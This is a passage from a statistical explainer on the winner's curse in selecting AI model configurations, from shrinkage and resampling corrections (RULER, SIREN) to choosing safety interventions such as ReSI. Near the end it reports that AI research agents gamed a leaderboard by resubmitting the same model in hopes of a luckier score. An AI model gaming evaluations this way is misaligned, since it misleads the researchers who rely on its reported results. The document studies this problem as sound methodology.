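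The developer could also fit the line to the observed pilot gains, but shrinking as well would then correct for noise twice. Noise in the pilots already flattens the fitted slope by the same factor that shrinkage applies. In this example the slope would be about 0.3, and 0.3 × 4.5 gives the same 1.4 points. This line works only for new pilots that are as noisy as the old ones.

Each past pair requires two full runs, one of the baseline and one of the new version, to measure the full-scale gain. The pairs should come from similar changes, tested at the same pilot size with the same benchmark and tuning, so that the new change is exchangeable with them. Giving full runs only to pilot winners does little harm, since the line already takes the pilot score into account. But winners tend to have similar pilot gains, which makes the slope hard to estimate, so a few full runs of middling candidates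 would help a good deal. Leaving out pairs because the full run gave disappointing results would make b too high.

Five recipes from *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) show how little we can conclude from a few pairs of small-model and large-model results. An automatic search found the recipes by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter model was then trained on the same data.

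| Score at 1.5 billion parameters | Score at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 42.2 | 51.9 |
| 42.0 | 51.9 |
| 39.1 | 49.2 |
| 36.3 | 51.8 |
| 34.8 | 50.3 |

The first recipe leads the fourth by 5.9 points at the small size and by 0.1 at the large one. A line fitted to the five pairs has a slope of 0.14, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.8. These five recipes were the top five of seven at both sizes, so adding the two weakest would probably make the line steeper.

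If pilot gains vary by 2 points and full-scale results scatter by 1 point, ten pairs would be enough to estimate b to within about 0.4 either way, and thirty to within 0.2. Few developers have thirty pairs at full scale. They could instead fit the line between two smaller sizes, such as the DataDecide models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, but they would then have to assume that the next increase in size behaves like the last one. The fading gain from small starting weights is a reason not to rely on that assumption.

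### When the measure changes too

Drug developers face a similar problem. A phase 2 cancer trial may measure how many patients' tumors shrink, while phase 3 measures how long patients live. A drug can truly shrink tumors without extending life by much, so a phase 2 result corrected for selection still doesn't estimate survival. Statisticians can fit the same kind of line across past trials to predict a drug's effect on survival from its effect on tumors. A line fitted to one class of drugs may be wrong for a drug that works differently.

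König and colleagues treat a change of model size and a change of measure as separate threats. A real effect in a smaller model may not carry over to the full-size one, and a developer who uses a substitute measure may be studying the wrong effect even at full size. One of their examples is estimating a benchmark score from a small subset of its questions, which fails for the best-performing models, the ones a developer is trying to pick out. Another is privacy testing, where researchers often fine-tune a model on private text for several passes to see how much it would leak after pretraining. Repetition makes models memorize more, so these tests tend to overestimate the leak.

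Developers often change both the model size and the measure between the pilot and the full run, for instance by using a small model's validation loss to predict a large model's benchmark accuracy. The slope b then also converts one unit into the other, so the developer can no longer expect it to lie between 0 and 1. If such a forecast fails, the developer cannot tell from the line alone whether the change in size or the change in measure caused the error. Scoring the large model on the pilot's measure as well would separate the two causes, and requires no further training.

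## Corrections from fresh data and resampling

Shrinkage requires a group of comparable candidates and an estimate of how much they truly differ. A developer who can get new test items needs neither, because the winner's score on those items is unbiased regardless of the other candidates. Without new items, a developer can still draw random subsets of the selection set, choose a winner on each, and measure how far that winner's score falls on the items left out.

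### Scoring the winner on a fresh set

The simplest remedy is to freeze the winning configuration, test it once on a fresh set and report that score. Call the fresh score F. Once the selection scores are in, the winner s is one particular configuration, and the fresh items had no part in choosing it. So

E[F | all selection scores] = θ_s

This is true for any number of candidates and any pattern of true scores, even if the errors are not normal. Like the conditionally unbiased estimator in a two-stage trial, F is right on average for the candidates actually tested.

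The drawback is variance, because F does not use the winner's results on the selection set. At a true score of about 70%, its mean squared error is 2,100 divided by the number of fresh items, in squared points. The table shows how many fresh items F needs to match the other estimates for the eight recipes with independent errors of 2.29 points and a true spread of 2.

| Estimate of the winner's true score | Mean squared error | Fresh items needed to match it |
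|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9.4 | about 220 |
| Lindley's shrinkage | 4.6 | about 460 |
| Shrinkage with μ and τ known | 2.3 | about 900 |

With 64 fresh items the mean squared error would be 33, far higher than without any correction. Hu and Tang's 64-item audit had the same problem in loops that had selected on 256 items.

A developer who has both a shrunken estimate and a fresh score F can combine them. Their errors are independent, so the best weights are inversely proportional to their mean squared errors. Suppose the winner scored 74.5% in the pilot, Lindley's estimate is 72.7%, and the winner gets 71.5% on 400 fresh items. The weights are then about 0.53 for the shrunken estimate and 0.47 for F, which gives a combined estimate of 72.1%. Its mean squared error is about 2.5, roughly half that of either estimate alone. Unlike F, it is biased for these particular recipes, but someone deciding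 whether to pay for a full training run should probably prefer it.

The fresh set also costs less than one might expect, because only the winner has to take it (and the baseline, if the developer wants to report a gain). Eight recipes with 400 questions each use 3,200 evaluations. The developer could instead give each recipe 350 questions and keep 400 for the winner, for the same total. By the earlier formula for the winner's true score, choosing on 350 questions instead of 400 lowers it by only 0.07 points on average. (If good questions are scarcer than computing time, the cost is higher, since a question kept for the fresh set cannot help choose among the recipes.)

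A fresh test set gives an unbiased score only if nobody uses it to choose a configuration. If a developer tests two equally good finalists on 400 new questions each and reports the higher score, that score is 1.3 points too high on average. Switching to the runner-up because the winner did poorly on the fresh set also counts as using it to choose. If the new questions are close copies of the old ones, the winner's luck on the old ones may carry over.

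### RULER, which resamples fewer tasks

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes RULER, a correction for public leaderboards, where new test items are rarely available. RULER uses only each model's result on each task, so a developer could also apply it to pilot logs.

RULER treats the benchmark as if it were the whole population of tasks. It draws m of the N tasks at random, with replacement, and ranks all the models again on that smaller set. The model that comes first in the resample was probably lucky there, and this time the size of its luck is known, because its score on all N tasks plays the part of its true score. Averaging over thousands of resamples gives

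adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (resample winner's score in the resample − its score on all N tasks)

The square root adjusts for the fact that a score on m tasks is noisier than a score on N tasks. Without it, the raw average would overstate the inflation on the full benchmark. Each resampled task includes every model's result on that task, which preserves the errors that the models share. The method doesn't require a separate estimate of σ.

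The standard bootstrap would set m equal to N. Xu and colleagues use fewer tasks because that underestimates the inflation when models are nearly tied. If two models are equally good but one is a point ahead by luck, the bootstrap treats that point as a real difference, and the luckier model wins too often in resamples of N tasks. Resampling fewer tasks adds noise, which makes the spurious point matter less. But it also makes real differences matter less, so m should not be too small. Xu and colleagues set m to N raised to the power 0.9, which is 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500.

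Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public code repositories. In a snapshot from February 2026, two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%. RULER lowers both scores by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. Because of the tie, they averaged the 1.12-point adjustment for first place with the smaller one for second place. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26%.

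RULER also gives each model a range of ranks that contains its rank in at least 80% of the resamples, and it groups neighbouring models into a tier when their ranges overlap. The table shows five of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Leader's score | Adjusted score | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 of 173 |
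| WildBench | 988 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 of 63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 of 208 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 of 81 |

Across all 14, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than 1 point on seven.

Xu and colleagues add that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. They conclude that a new leader should be ahead by more than the estimated inflation. This precaution is sensible but stricter than it looks, because the old leader's winning score was also inflated on the same tasks, and the two inflations partly cancel in the difference.

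### Did the adjustment work?

To test RULER, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models and computed the adjustment on one half, then scored the same models on the other. Without correction, the winner's score was too high by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and RULER reduced the average size of the error to 0.73. (These figures are for half-sized benchmarks, where inflation is larger than on the full ones.)

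RULER's results varied by benchmark. The error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.8 to 3.2 on LiveBench instruction following. On Tau2 Airline, RULER subtracted 5.9 points when the inflation was 4.4. It increased the error on two of the 14 benchmarks, both of which had a clear leader and so almost no inflation to remove.

Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the SWE-bench Verified results and used it to simulate 100 benchmarks, each with 173 models whose true scores they knew. This allowed a direct comparison with shrinkage. The table gives the errors in the winner's score, in points.

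| Correction | Remaining bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| RULER | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The half-split method measures how far the winner's score drops from one random half of the tasks to the other, then scales that drop to the full benchmark. It removed nearly all of the bias, but its adjustment varied more than RULER's.

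Shrinkage did badly here, lowering the winner's score by only 0.32 points on average, probably because the 173 entries range from weak old systems to the best current ones. Their true scores are so far apart that, under the fitted prior, almost every difference counts as real. The few leaders were much closer to one another than that prior implies. This result is a good reason not to shrink a leaderboard toward its overall average, but it is weak evidence about how shrinkage would do on eight mixtures of the same data sources, which would be a far more suitable group.

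RULER can also correct too much. In another simulation, two models with true scores of 50% and 60% attempted 500 tasks. The better model nearly always won and its score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18 on average. With true scores of 50% and 50.5%, the inflation was 1.25 points and RULER removed about 1.0. Like Lindley's estimator, it works best when the leaders are close.

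The amount it subtracts also depends on m. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment for first place rises from 1.12 to 1.91 points as the exponent falls from 0.9 to 0.4. In simulations with closely spaced models, every exponent in that range was about equally accurate over the whole ranking. But a single benchmark's data are not enough to determine which exponent is best for its leader, so the 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified is a rough figure.

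RULER corrects only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. It treats the recorded answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for noise from sampling new answers or training with another seed. It also assumes that nobody designed the models around earlier results on the same tasks.

### SIREN, which averages over repeated splits

Zhang and colleagues tested their own reporting method, SIREN, in their prompt-tuning experiments on MMLU-Pro. Once the search for prompts has finished, the developer freezes a shortlist and scores every prompt on it with questions that the search did not use. In the experiments, the shortlist had six or ten prompts, the search used 100 questions, and the evaluation used more than a thousand.

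SIREN then splits the evaluation questions in half at random ten times. In each split, one half sets a weight for each prompt and the other half scores the prompts. If S_k is the score of prompt k on the first half, its weight is

exp(S_k/T) / Σ exp(S_j/T)

This is the *softmax* function, and the temperature T controls how strongly it favors the best prompt. The estimate for each split is the weighted average of the scores on the second half, and SIREN averages the ten estimates. Within each split, SIREN sets the weights and scores the prompts on different questions, so the winner's luck on one half does not carry over to the other.

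A question affects the estimate directly when it is in the scoring half and indirectly, through the weights, when it is in the other half, so the confidence interval has to account for both effects. SIREN calculates each question's total influence, then multiplies these influences by random draws from a normal distribution, thousands of times, to see how much the estimate would vary with a new set of questions. This takes far less computing than repeating all the splits for each draw. In simulations with between 100 and 2,000 questions, the 95% intervals contained the target 93.9% to 95.9% of the time.

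This calculation requires smooth weights. If SIREN gave all the weight to the best prompt, a tiny change in the scores could switch the winner, and a formula based on small influences would not account for that switch. When Zhang and colleagues simulated two prompts of similar quality, interval coverage fell as low as 89.8% with all the weight on the winner, but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with softmax weights.

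Zhang and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro whether each method correctly classified the tuned system as better or worse than the default prompt. They used eleven models at four search budgets, giving 44 comparisons for each combination of subject and search method.

| Subject and search method | Correct verdicts, naive | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
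| Mathematics, DSPy | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

SIREN's win is less decisive than it looks, because "correct" here means agreement with SIREN's own target, the nearly equal-weighted average of the shortlist (T was 1). A developer would normally deploy the best prompt instead.

For example, in the random-search test on mathematics, the model InternLM scored 24.5% with the default prompt. Its best tuned prompt had a naive score of 26.4%, but choosing the prompt on one half of the data and scoring it on the other gave 25.6%. SIREN's estimate was 24.5%. A developer who used the best prompt probably gained about one percentage point from tuning, but the naive verdict that tuning helped counts as wrong in the table because the average prompt was no better than the default.

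Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The average absolute error was 0.22 points for the naive score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got 165 of 176 verdicts right. So most of SIREN's advantage in the table comes from the choice of target. A lower temperature would bring the target closer to the best prompt, but it would also make the weights change more abruptly near a tie, where the intervals are most likely to fail. At a T of 0.01, a prompt that scores one point higher gets 2.7 times the weight.

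SIREN's guarantee is also conditional on the shortlist from the finished search, so the interval does not include the variation a developer would see by rerunning the search and getting different prompts. The guarantee requires a large sample of independent questions that had no influence on the search.

Splitting is most clearly useful when one team has searched more than another. Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems with equally good prompts, using 500 questions. One team tried three prompts and the other tried 50. The first team's best score was 1.5 points too high on average and the second team's was 4.0 points too high, so the second team appeared to have the better system 94% of the time. SIREN's estimates were off by at most 0.3 points on average. A company comparing its own pilots would see the same bias if one research group had tried many more recipes than another.

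### Intervals that allow for the choice

RULER's ranges describe ranks, and SIREN's intervals describe a weighted average. Someone who wants a confidence interval for the winner's own true score can use a method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, which starts from the cut-off bell curve in their explanation of the winner's curse. In the eight-recipe example, the winner scored 74.5% and the runner-up 72.5%, so the cut is at 72.5. If its true score is θ, the chance of a winning score of 74.5 or more is

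Φ((θ − 74.5)/σ) / Φ((θ − 72.5)/σ)

with Φ as in the Cohen–Sackrowitz formula. With σ at 2.29, this chance is one half when θ is 73.5, so 73.5 is the *median-unbiased* estimate, one that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The chance is 2.5% when θ is 64.3 and 97.5% when θ is 78.9, and these two values are the ends of the 95% interval. The interval covers the winner's true score 95% of the time for any fixed set of true scores, even among only those pilots in which this recipe won.

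The lower end is very low because the runner-up was close, so a much worse recipe could have produced the same result by luck. If the runner-up had scored 74.4%, the lower end would be far below zero, which is not a possible score.

Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a *hybrid* interval. They start with intervals wide enough to cover all eight true scores at once 99.5% of the time. They then apply the conditional method only to values inside the winner's interval, with a slightly stricter error rate that keeps total coverage at 95%. In the example, the hybrid interval cannot go below 66.7, however close the runner-up is. But Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals too wide in their simulations, covering the true value more often than needed.

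The *zoom correction*, which Zrnic and Fithian proposed in 2024, avoids conditioning on the winner. For any hypothetical set of true scores, Δ_k is how far recipe k's true score is below the best one. The method allows each observed score to differ from its true score by up to r or Δ_k/2, whichever is larger, and uses the smallest r that keeps all eight scores within their limits 95% of the time.

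If Δ_k/2 is larger than r for some weak recipe, that recipe's observed score stays below the midpoint between its true score and the best recipe's true score, while the best recipe's observed score stays above that midpoint. The weak recipe therefore cannot win, and the winner's observed score is within r of its true score. Because the developer does not know the true scores, the interval includes every value of the winner's true score that fits the data under some possible set of true scores.

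If all eight recipes are equally good, r is 6.2 points. It falls to 4.5 points, the same as for a single recipe named in advance, if one recipe is 20 points better than the rest. Candidates that had no real chance of winning therefore have almost no effect on r. The method also works when recipes share test items, as long as the developer calculates r from the recipes' joint errors.

The next table compares intervals for the winner that scored 74.5%.

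| 95% interval | Range | When it has 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.0 to 79.0 | For a recipe named before the pilot |
| Simultaneous, for all eight recipes | 68.3 to 80.7 | For any true scores (at least 95%) |
| Conditional | 64.3 to 78.9 | For any true scores, given which recipe won |
| Bayesian, with μ = 70 and τ = 2 | 69.0 to 74.9 | On average over recipes drawn from the prior |

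The Bayesian interval is less than half as wide as the conditional one, but it is not guaranteed to contain the true score at its stated rate for every fixed set of true scores. If one recipe has a true score of 76% and the other seven have 70%, the interval contains the winner's true score in fewer than four in ten of the pilots that the 76% recipe wins. If all eight have a true score of 70%, it almost always contains the winner's true score. A regulator or outside auditor who does not share the developer's prior would have good reason to ask for one of the other intervals, or for a fresh score with its ordinary interval.

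### No correction was best throughout

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments, some of them matched to data from an online testing platform. The corrections included the bootstrap and *cross-fitting*, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and scores it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the scores. They measured the true difference between treatments by *Cohen's d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. They recommend the following for bias and regret.

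| True difference (Cohen's d) | Least bias, against the winner's true score | Least bias, against the best candidate's true score | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Naive |
| 0.8 | Naive | Naive | Naive |

Resampling methods such as the bootstrap often had low mean squared error when the differences were moderate, but they were sensitive to their settings. A setting that worked well for small differences did worse when there were no differences.

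When one treatment is far ahead, the naive estimate has almost no bias and uses all the data. When the treatments are nearly equal, cross-fitting may choose different winners on different parts of the data, but this does no harm because their true scores are about the same.

Cross-fitting tends to underestimate the winner, because a recipe chosen on less data tends to be worse. For the eight recipes with a true spread of 2 points, choosing on 200 questions instead of 400 lowers the winner's average true score by about 0.4 points, so cross-fitting on halves would underestimate the actual winner by that much. A developer can reduce this bias to less than 0.1 points by choosing on nine tenths of the questions, scoring on the remaining tenth and rotating through all ten parts.

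The values of d don't apply directly to planning a pilot. On a test where models get about 70% right, the standard deviation of a single answer is 46 points, so a d of 0.2 is a difference of 9 points, far more than the difference between most data recipes. But d doesn't account for sample size, and with thousands of questions even a 2-point difference can be large compared with the noise. Whether the naive score is safe depends on the ratio of the difference to its standard error.

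Naive selection had the lowest regret because it uses all the data to choose. Corrections also make an estimate more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that this can stop a company from adopting a new version that is better than its default. A developer can avoid much of this problem by choosing with all the selection data and correcting only the score it reports. Berman and colleagues also propose an interval for that score based on empirical likelihood, which does not assume normal errors. The interval reached its stated coverage in every setting they simulated.

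### Testing an upgrade on the old items

Comparisons on the selection set can remain biased even after the developer corrects the winner's reported score. If the winner becomes the new baseline, the questions it answered correctly by luck make any upgrade tested on the same set look worse by comparison, as in Chen and Li's experiments.

A calculation shows how that affects the decision to accept an upgrade. Suppose the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, and the developer accepts the upgrade only if it is significantly better in a one-sided 5% test, which requires a measured gain of 2.6 points. Suppose also that reusing the questions lowers the measured gain by 1.5 points.

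| True gain of the upgrade | Chance of passing on fresh questions | Chance of passing on reused questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 points | 59% | 24% |

Reuse makes false upgrades ten times rarer, which is the protection Chen and Li describe, but it also blocks more than half of the real upgrades that would otherwise have passed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many upgrades are worthless. A developer who wants a stricter test can instead raise the threshold on fresh questions and know how strict the test is.

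The protection is also unreliable. If the developer tries twenty upgrades on the old questions and tests only the best, that upgrade's score is also inflated. The two inflations may cancel, or they may leave the estimated gain too high. Scoring the old winner and the upgrade together on new questions removes both inflations.

### When a model predicts the scores

Fresh items remove the winner's luck only if the developer observes real outcomes on them. Often another model supplies the outcomes, for example a language model that grades answers in place of people. Suppose the grader has a systematic error b_k for candidate k, perhaps because it likes long answers and some candidates write longer ones. The measured score is then

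true score + b_k + noise

Scoring the winner on new questions changes the noise but not b_k, the grader's error on candidate k. Selection favors candidates with a high b_k as well as lucky ones, so the winner's fresh score is still too high. Splitting the data also fails, because the grader makes the same error on both halves.

If b_k varies among the eight recipes with a standard deviation of 2 points, as much as their true scores do, and σ is 2.29, the winner's b_k averages 1.6 points. Fresh questions would not reduce this average, however many were used. Adding questions to the selection set would raise it slightly, to as much as 2.0 points, because with less noise the grader's preferences have more influence on which recipe wins.

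A statistical model that fills in missing results can cause similar errors. PromptEval, which Zhang and colleagues compared with SIREN, reduces computation by testing only some combinations of prompt and question. It predicts the other results from each prompt's ability and each question's difficulty. With 5% of the combinations observed, its estimates for the mathematics prompts from DSPy were more than 8 points below the reference. With 20% or more observed, they were between 1.3 and 2 points above it, close to the naive score. Checking the estimates against a second half of the questions would not have revealed either error if the same fitted model had filled in that half's results.

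The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the winner's answers to the fresh questions. The average amount by which the grading model's scores exceed theirs is an estimate of the winner's b_k, and subtracting it corrects the winner's score. The sample can be fairly small if the grading model usually agrees with people. If they disagree on one answer in ten, 400 human grades would estimate b_k to within about 1.6 points, the same precision as a comparison of two models that disagree that often.

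## Choosing and reporting a safety intervention

A developer choosing a safety intervention usually wants the configuration with the lowest failure rate rather than the highest score, so lucky noise makes the chosen configuration look safer than it is.

### Ten variants that all fail on 5% of prompts

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, each with a different safety intervention, and tests each one on 200 harmful requests, counting a harmful answer as a failure. Suppose also that every variant's true failure rate is 5%. Each should then fail about 10 times, and its measured failure rate has a standard error of 1.54 percentage points. For ten candidates κ is also 1.54, so by the normal approximation the lowest measured rate averages 5 − 1.54 × 1.54 = 2.6%.

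The exact value comes from the binomial distribution. If F(j) is the chance that one variant has j or fewer failures, the chance that all ten have more than j is (1 − F(j))¹⁰. Summing this over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average lowest count, which is 5.56 failures, or 2.8%. The normal approximation is slightly too low because it leaves out the skew of the counts, which cannot fall below zero. In 47% of such pilots the winner has five failures or fewer, so its measured rate is at most half its true rate.

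An error of 2.2 points would be modest for a test score of 70%, but here it hides nearly half the risk. Someone who expects 28 failures per thousand harmful requests will get 50. The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. If all ten variants truly fail on 1% of requests, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them will have no failures in 200. (These figures assume independent errors. Shared requests would reduce the understatement.)

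### Shrinking a count of failures

Normal shrinkage works badly with so few failures. If the developer calculates the standard error from the winner's own failure rate, a rate that is low by luck also makes the standard error too small. At zero failures the standard error is zero, so the formula doesn't shrink the winner's rate at all.

A *beta* prior avoids this. Its density for a failure rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and it acts roughly like a record of a + b earlier requests with a failures among them. The likelihood of x failures in n requests is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x). Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, whose mean is

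(a + x)/(a + b + n)

This method is called *beta-binomial shrinkage*. With a = 10 and b = 190, the prior average is 5%. If a variant fails on 5 of 200 requests, its estimated failure rate is (5 + 10)/(200 + 200) = 3.75%. This is halfway between the measured 2.5% and the prior average because the prior has the same weight as 200 test requests.

A variant with no failures gets an estimated failure rate of 10/400 = 2.5%. That estimate comes mostly from the prior, and a flat prior with a = b = 1 would give 0.5%. A developer with little basis for a prior might prefer to report an upper limit. For a variant named in advance, no failures in 200 requests means a true rate of at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence. For the best of ten, the limit must hold for all ten variants at once, which raises it to 2.6%.

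The developer can also estimate a and b from the variants' own failure counts. If m is the average failure rate, the variance of the counts should be

n m(1 − m) × (a + b + n)/(a + b + 1)

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance that chance alone would produce. It is 9.5 when m is 5% and n is 200. The table compares two pilots with the same average and the same winning count.

| Pilot | Failures of the ten variants | Variance | Winner's estimated rate |
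|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 16, 18 | 19.1 | 3.7% |
| B | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 8.7 | 5.0% |

In pilot A, solving for a + b gives about 196, close to its value in the prior used above. In pilot B, the counts vary less than expected from chance alone, so there is no sign of real differences and the winner's estimate is the group average.

If none of the ten variants fails, the developer cannot estimate a and b from their counts. Two thousand separate requests without a failure would show only that the average rate is probably below 0.15%. To rank the variants, the developer would need harder requests or many more requests.

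### Passing a gate is also a selection

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so developers look for the lowest failure rate among variants that are still useful. They usually set a *gate*, such as a drop of no more than 3 points on a capability test, but a variant can pass it by luck.

A variant that truly loses 4 points, measured with a standard error of 3 points, passes the gate 37% of the time. When it passes, its measured loss averages only 0.9 points. The eventual winner may therefore look both safer and more capable than it is. If an intervention lowers the failure rate by making the model refuse more of everything, the variants with the lowest failure rates will often be close to the gate, where measurement noise has the most effect on whether they pass.

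Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Their capability check rejected a method only if the 95% interval for one of its capability scores lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. All ten reported methods passed, yet instruction-following scores fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chance would rarely lower all ten. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse in capability.

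A stricter gate accepts a variant only when the data show that the loss is tolerable. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, tested this idea on a simulated ride-hailing platform. The platform chose which zones should get driver incentives, subject to a limit on lost trips in underserved zones. A rule based on point estimates broke the limit in 16% of its selections. A second rule required a confidence bound to meet the limit, with the bound valid for all candidates at once and including an allowance for bias. It broke the limit in 0.06% of its selections, but selected nothing in about a quarter of the simulations.

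Such a gate needs a lot of test items. If a variant and the original model disagree on 10% of items and the limit is 3 points, the gate needs about 690 items to have an 80% chance of passing a variant that has lost nothing.

### How ReSI chooses an update

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that improves a model's safety in rounds. Each round starts by collecting requests that make the current model give harmful answers. The system has three sources of such requests and up to three training methods, and it trains a small pilot on each combination. It may also repeat one pilot with more data, for up to ten in all. It ranks the pilots by *safety gain*, the fall in the failure rate on 128 held-out requests from a benchmark, and trains the best two at full scale. If the current model already fails on fewer than 5% of requests from that benchmark, the system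 instead ranks the pilots on 50 requests from a harder one, H-CoT.

By default, each full-scale version then answers 50 harmless requests and 50 instruction-following prompts, and it passes if it scores no more than 3 points below the original model on each set. ReSI can revise a failing version up to three times in each training phase, and it tests every revision on the same items. The passing version with the largest safety gain becomes the new model.

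If the share of 50 harmless requests that a model answers may fall by at most 3 percentage points, a new version can refuse only one more request than the original did. If the original answered all 50, a version with a true answer rate of only 94% would pass about 19% of the time. With a first attempt and three equally poor revisions, the chance that at least one passes would be 57% if their errors were independent, and somewhat lower if all four were tested on the same requests.

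Zheng and colleagues report three pilots that failed on 15, 8 and 15 of the 50 H-CoT requests. ReSI scaled up the pilot with 8 failures (16%), using four times as many training examples, and the full-scale version failed on 26% of the same requests. The recipe also changed in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the increase arose because the pilot's result was lucky. Beta-binomial shrinkage fitted to the three pilots would have predicted about 21%, although three counts are very few for estimating a prior. After a further training phase, ReSI kept a checkpoint that failed on 2 of the 50 requests over one that failed on 4.

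The final results for this model include the same 4% failure rate on H-CoT that led to its selection. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such results are not independent evidence. The next table shows which of their tests do provide independent evidence.

| Test | Items used to choose | Items in the final results | Fresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | 128 | 2,000 | Yes |
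| HarmBench (harmful requests) | None | 400 | Yes |
| X-Teaming (harmful conversations) | None | 159 | Yes |
| H-CoT (harmful requests) | 50 | 50 | No |
| XS-Test (harmless requests) | 50 | 250 | Partly |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 50 | 541 | Partly |

The fresh results leave little doubt that ReSI works. On X-Teaming, the average failure rate of four models fell from 86% to 31%. On H-CoT, the rate for the model in the example fell from 72% to 4%, which is also far too large a drop to be luck. But the 4% is very uncertain, because even for a model chosen in advance, 2 failures in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

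The gate also doesn't prevent losses on tests it leaves out. Ministral, one of the four models, lost 5.1 points on a set of hard science questions and 3.3 points on MMLU-Pro, neither of which was part of the gate.

For all four models, the search ended when no new version passed the gate. There may have been little left to gain, or the search may have hit the lock-in that Hu and Tang described, in which a baseline with a lucky score is hard to beat on the same items. A fresh validation set in each round would help separate the two explanations. The question matters beyond this experiment because *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a later model whose developers used ReSI and its selection rule.

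### The best of 150 methods

Chen and colleagues' agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried far more candidates than ReSI does. When Chen and colleagues compare the agents with human researchers, they warn that the agents' result is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good, the best would look more than two and a half standard errors better than it is. The human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, so the best human idea was typically the best of about four. If those four were equally good, the best would look one standard error better than it is.

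Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of this work, reports that the agents closed 82% of the safety gap on deception in one run and 85% on average over several. Averaging over runs makes the figure more stable but doesn't remove the bias, because the average is taken over each run's best score.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods in two more stages to find out whether the gains were real. The top method for each problem beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every problem in the Petri audit, which had not been used to select them. This is good evidence that the methods help, but Petri measures behavior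 on a different scale, so its results can't be used to estimate how inflated the original benchmark scores were.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set produced an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the best set was selected using Petri, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

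Some agents deliberately took advantage of the noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Averaging repeated scores of the same model, instead of keeping the best, would remove the incentive to resubmit.

Anthropic also retested the winners of an earlier project. In *Automated alignment researchers*, it took the two best methods from a search on chat tasks and tried them on mathematics and coding, scoring each by the share of a performance gap it closed. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain later vanished in production. These tests changed the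 task or the model as well as the data, so the disappointing results may have little to do with selection.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes give the score of the best of several configurations too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports the highest score that any single-agent configuration reached on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When better cheating detection disqualified nine more answers, Anthropic lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. It made a similar correction for Claude Opus 4.6, from 83.97% to 83.73%. In both cases it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration. This removes illegitimate answers but not any luck in the selection, because the questions are the same. The effect of that luck is probably small, because the size of the corrections implies that the test has more than 1,200 questions.

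Zhu and colleagues published a shrunken estimate for the chatbot Ash, but no developer seems to have done so for a safety intervention.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

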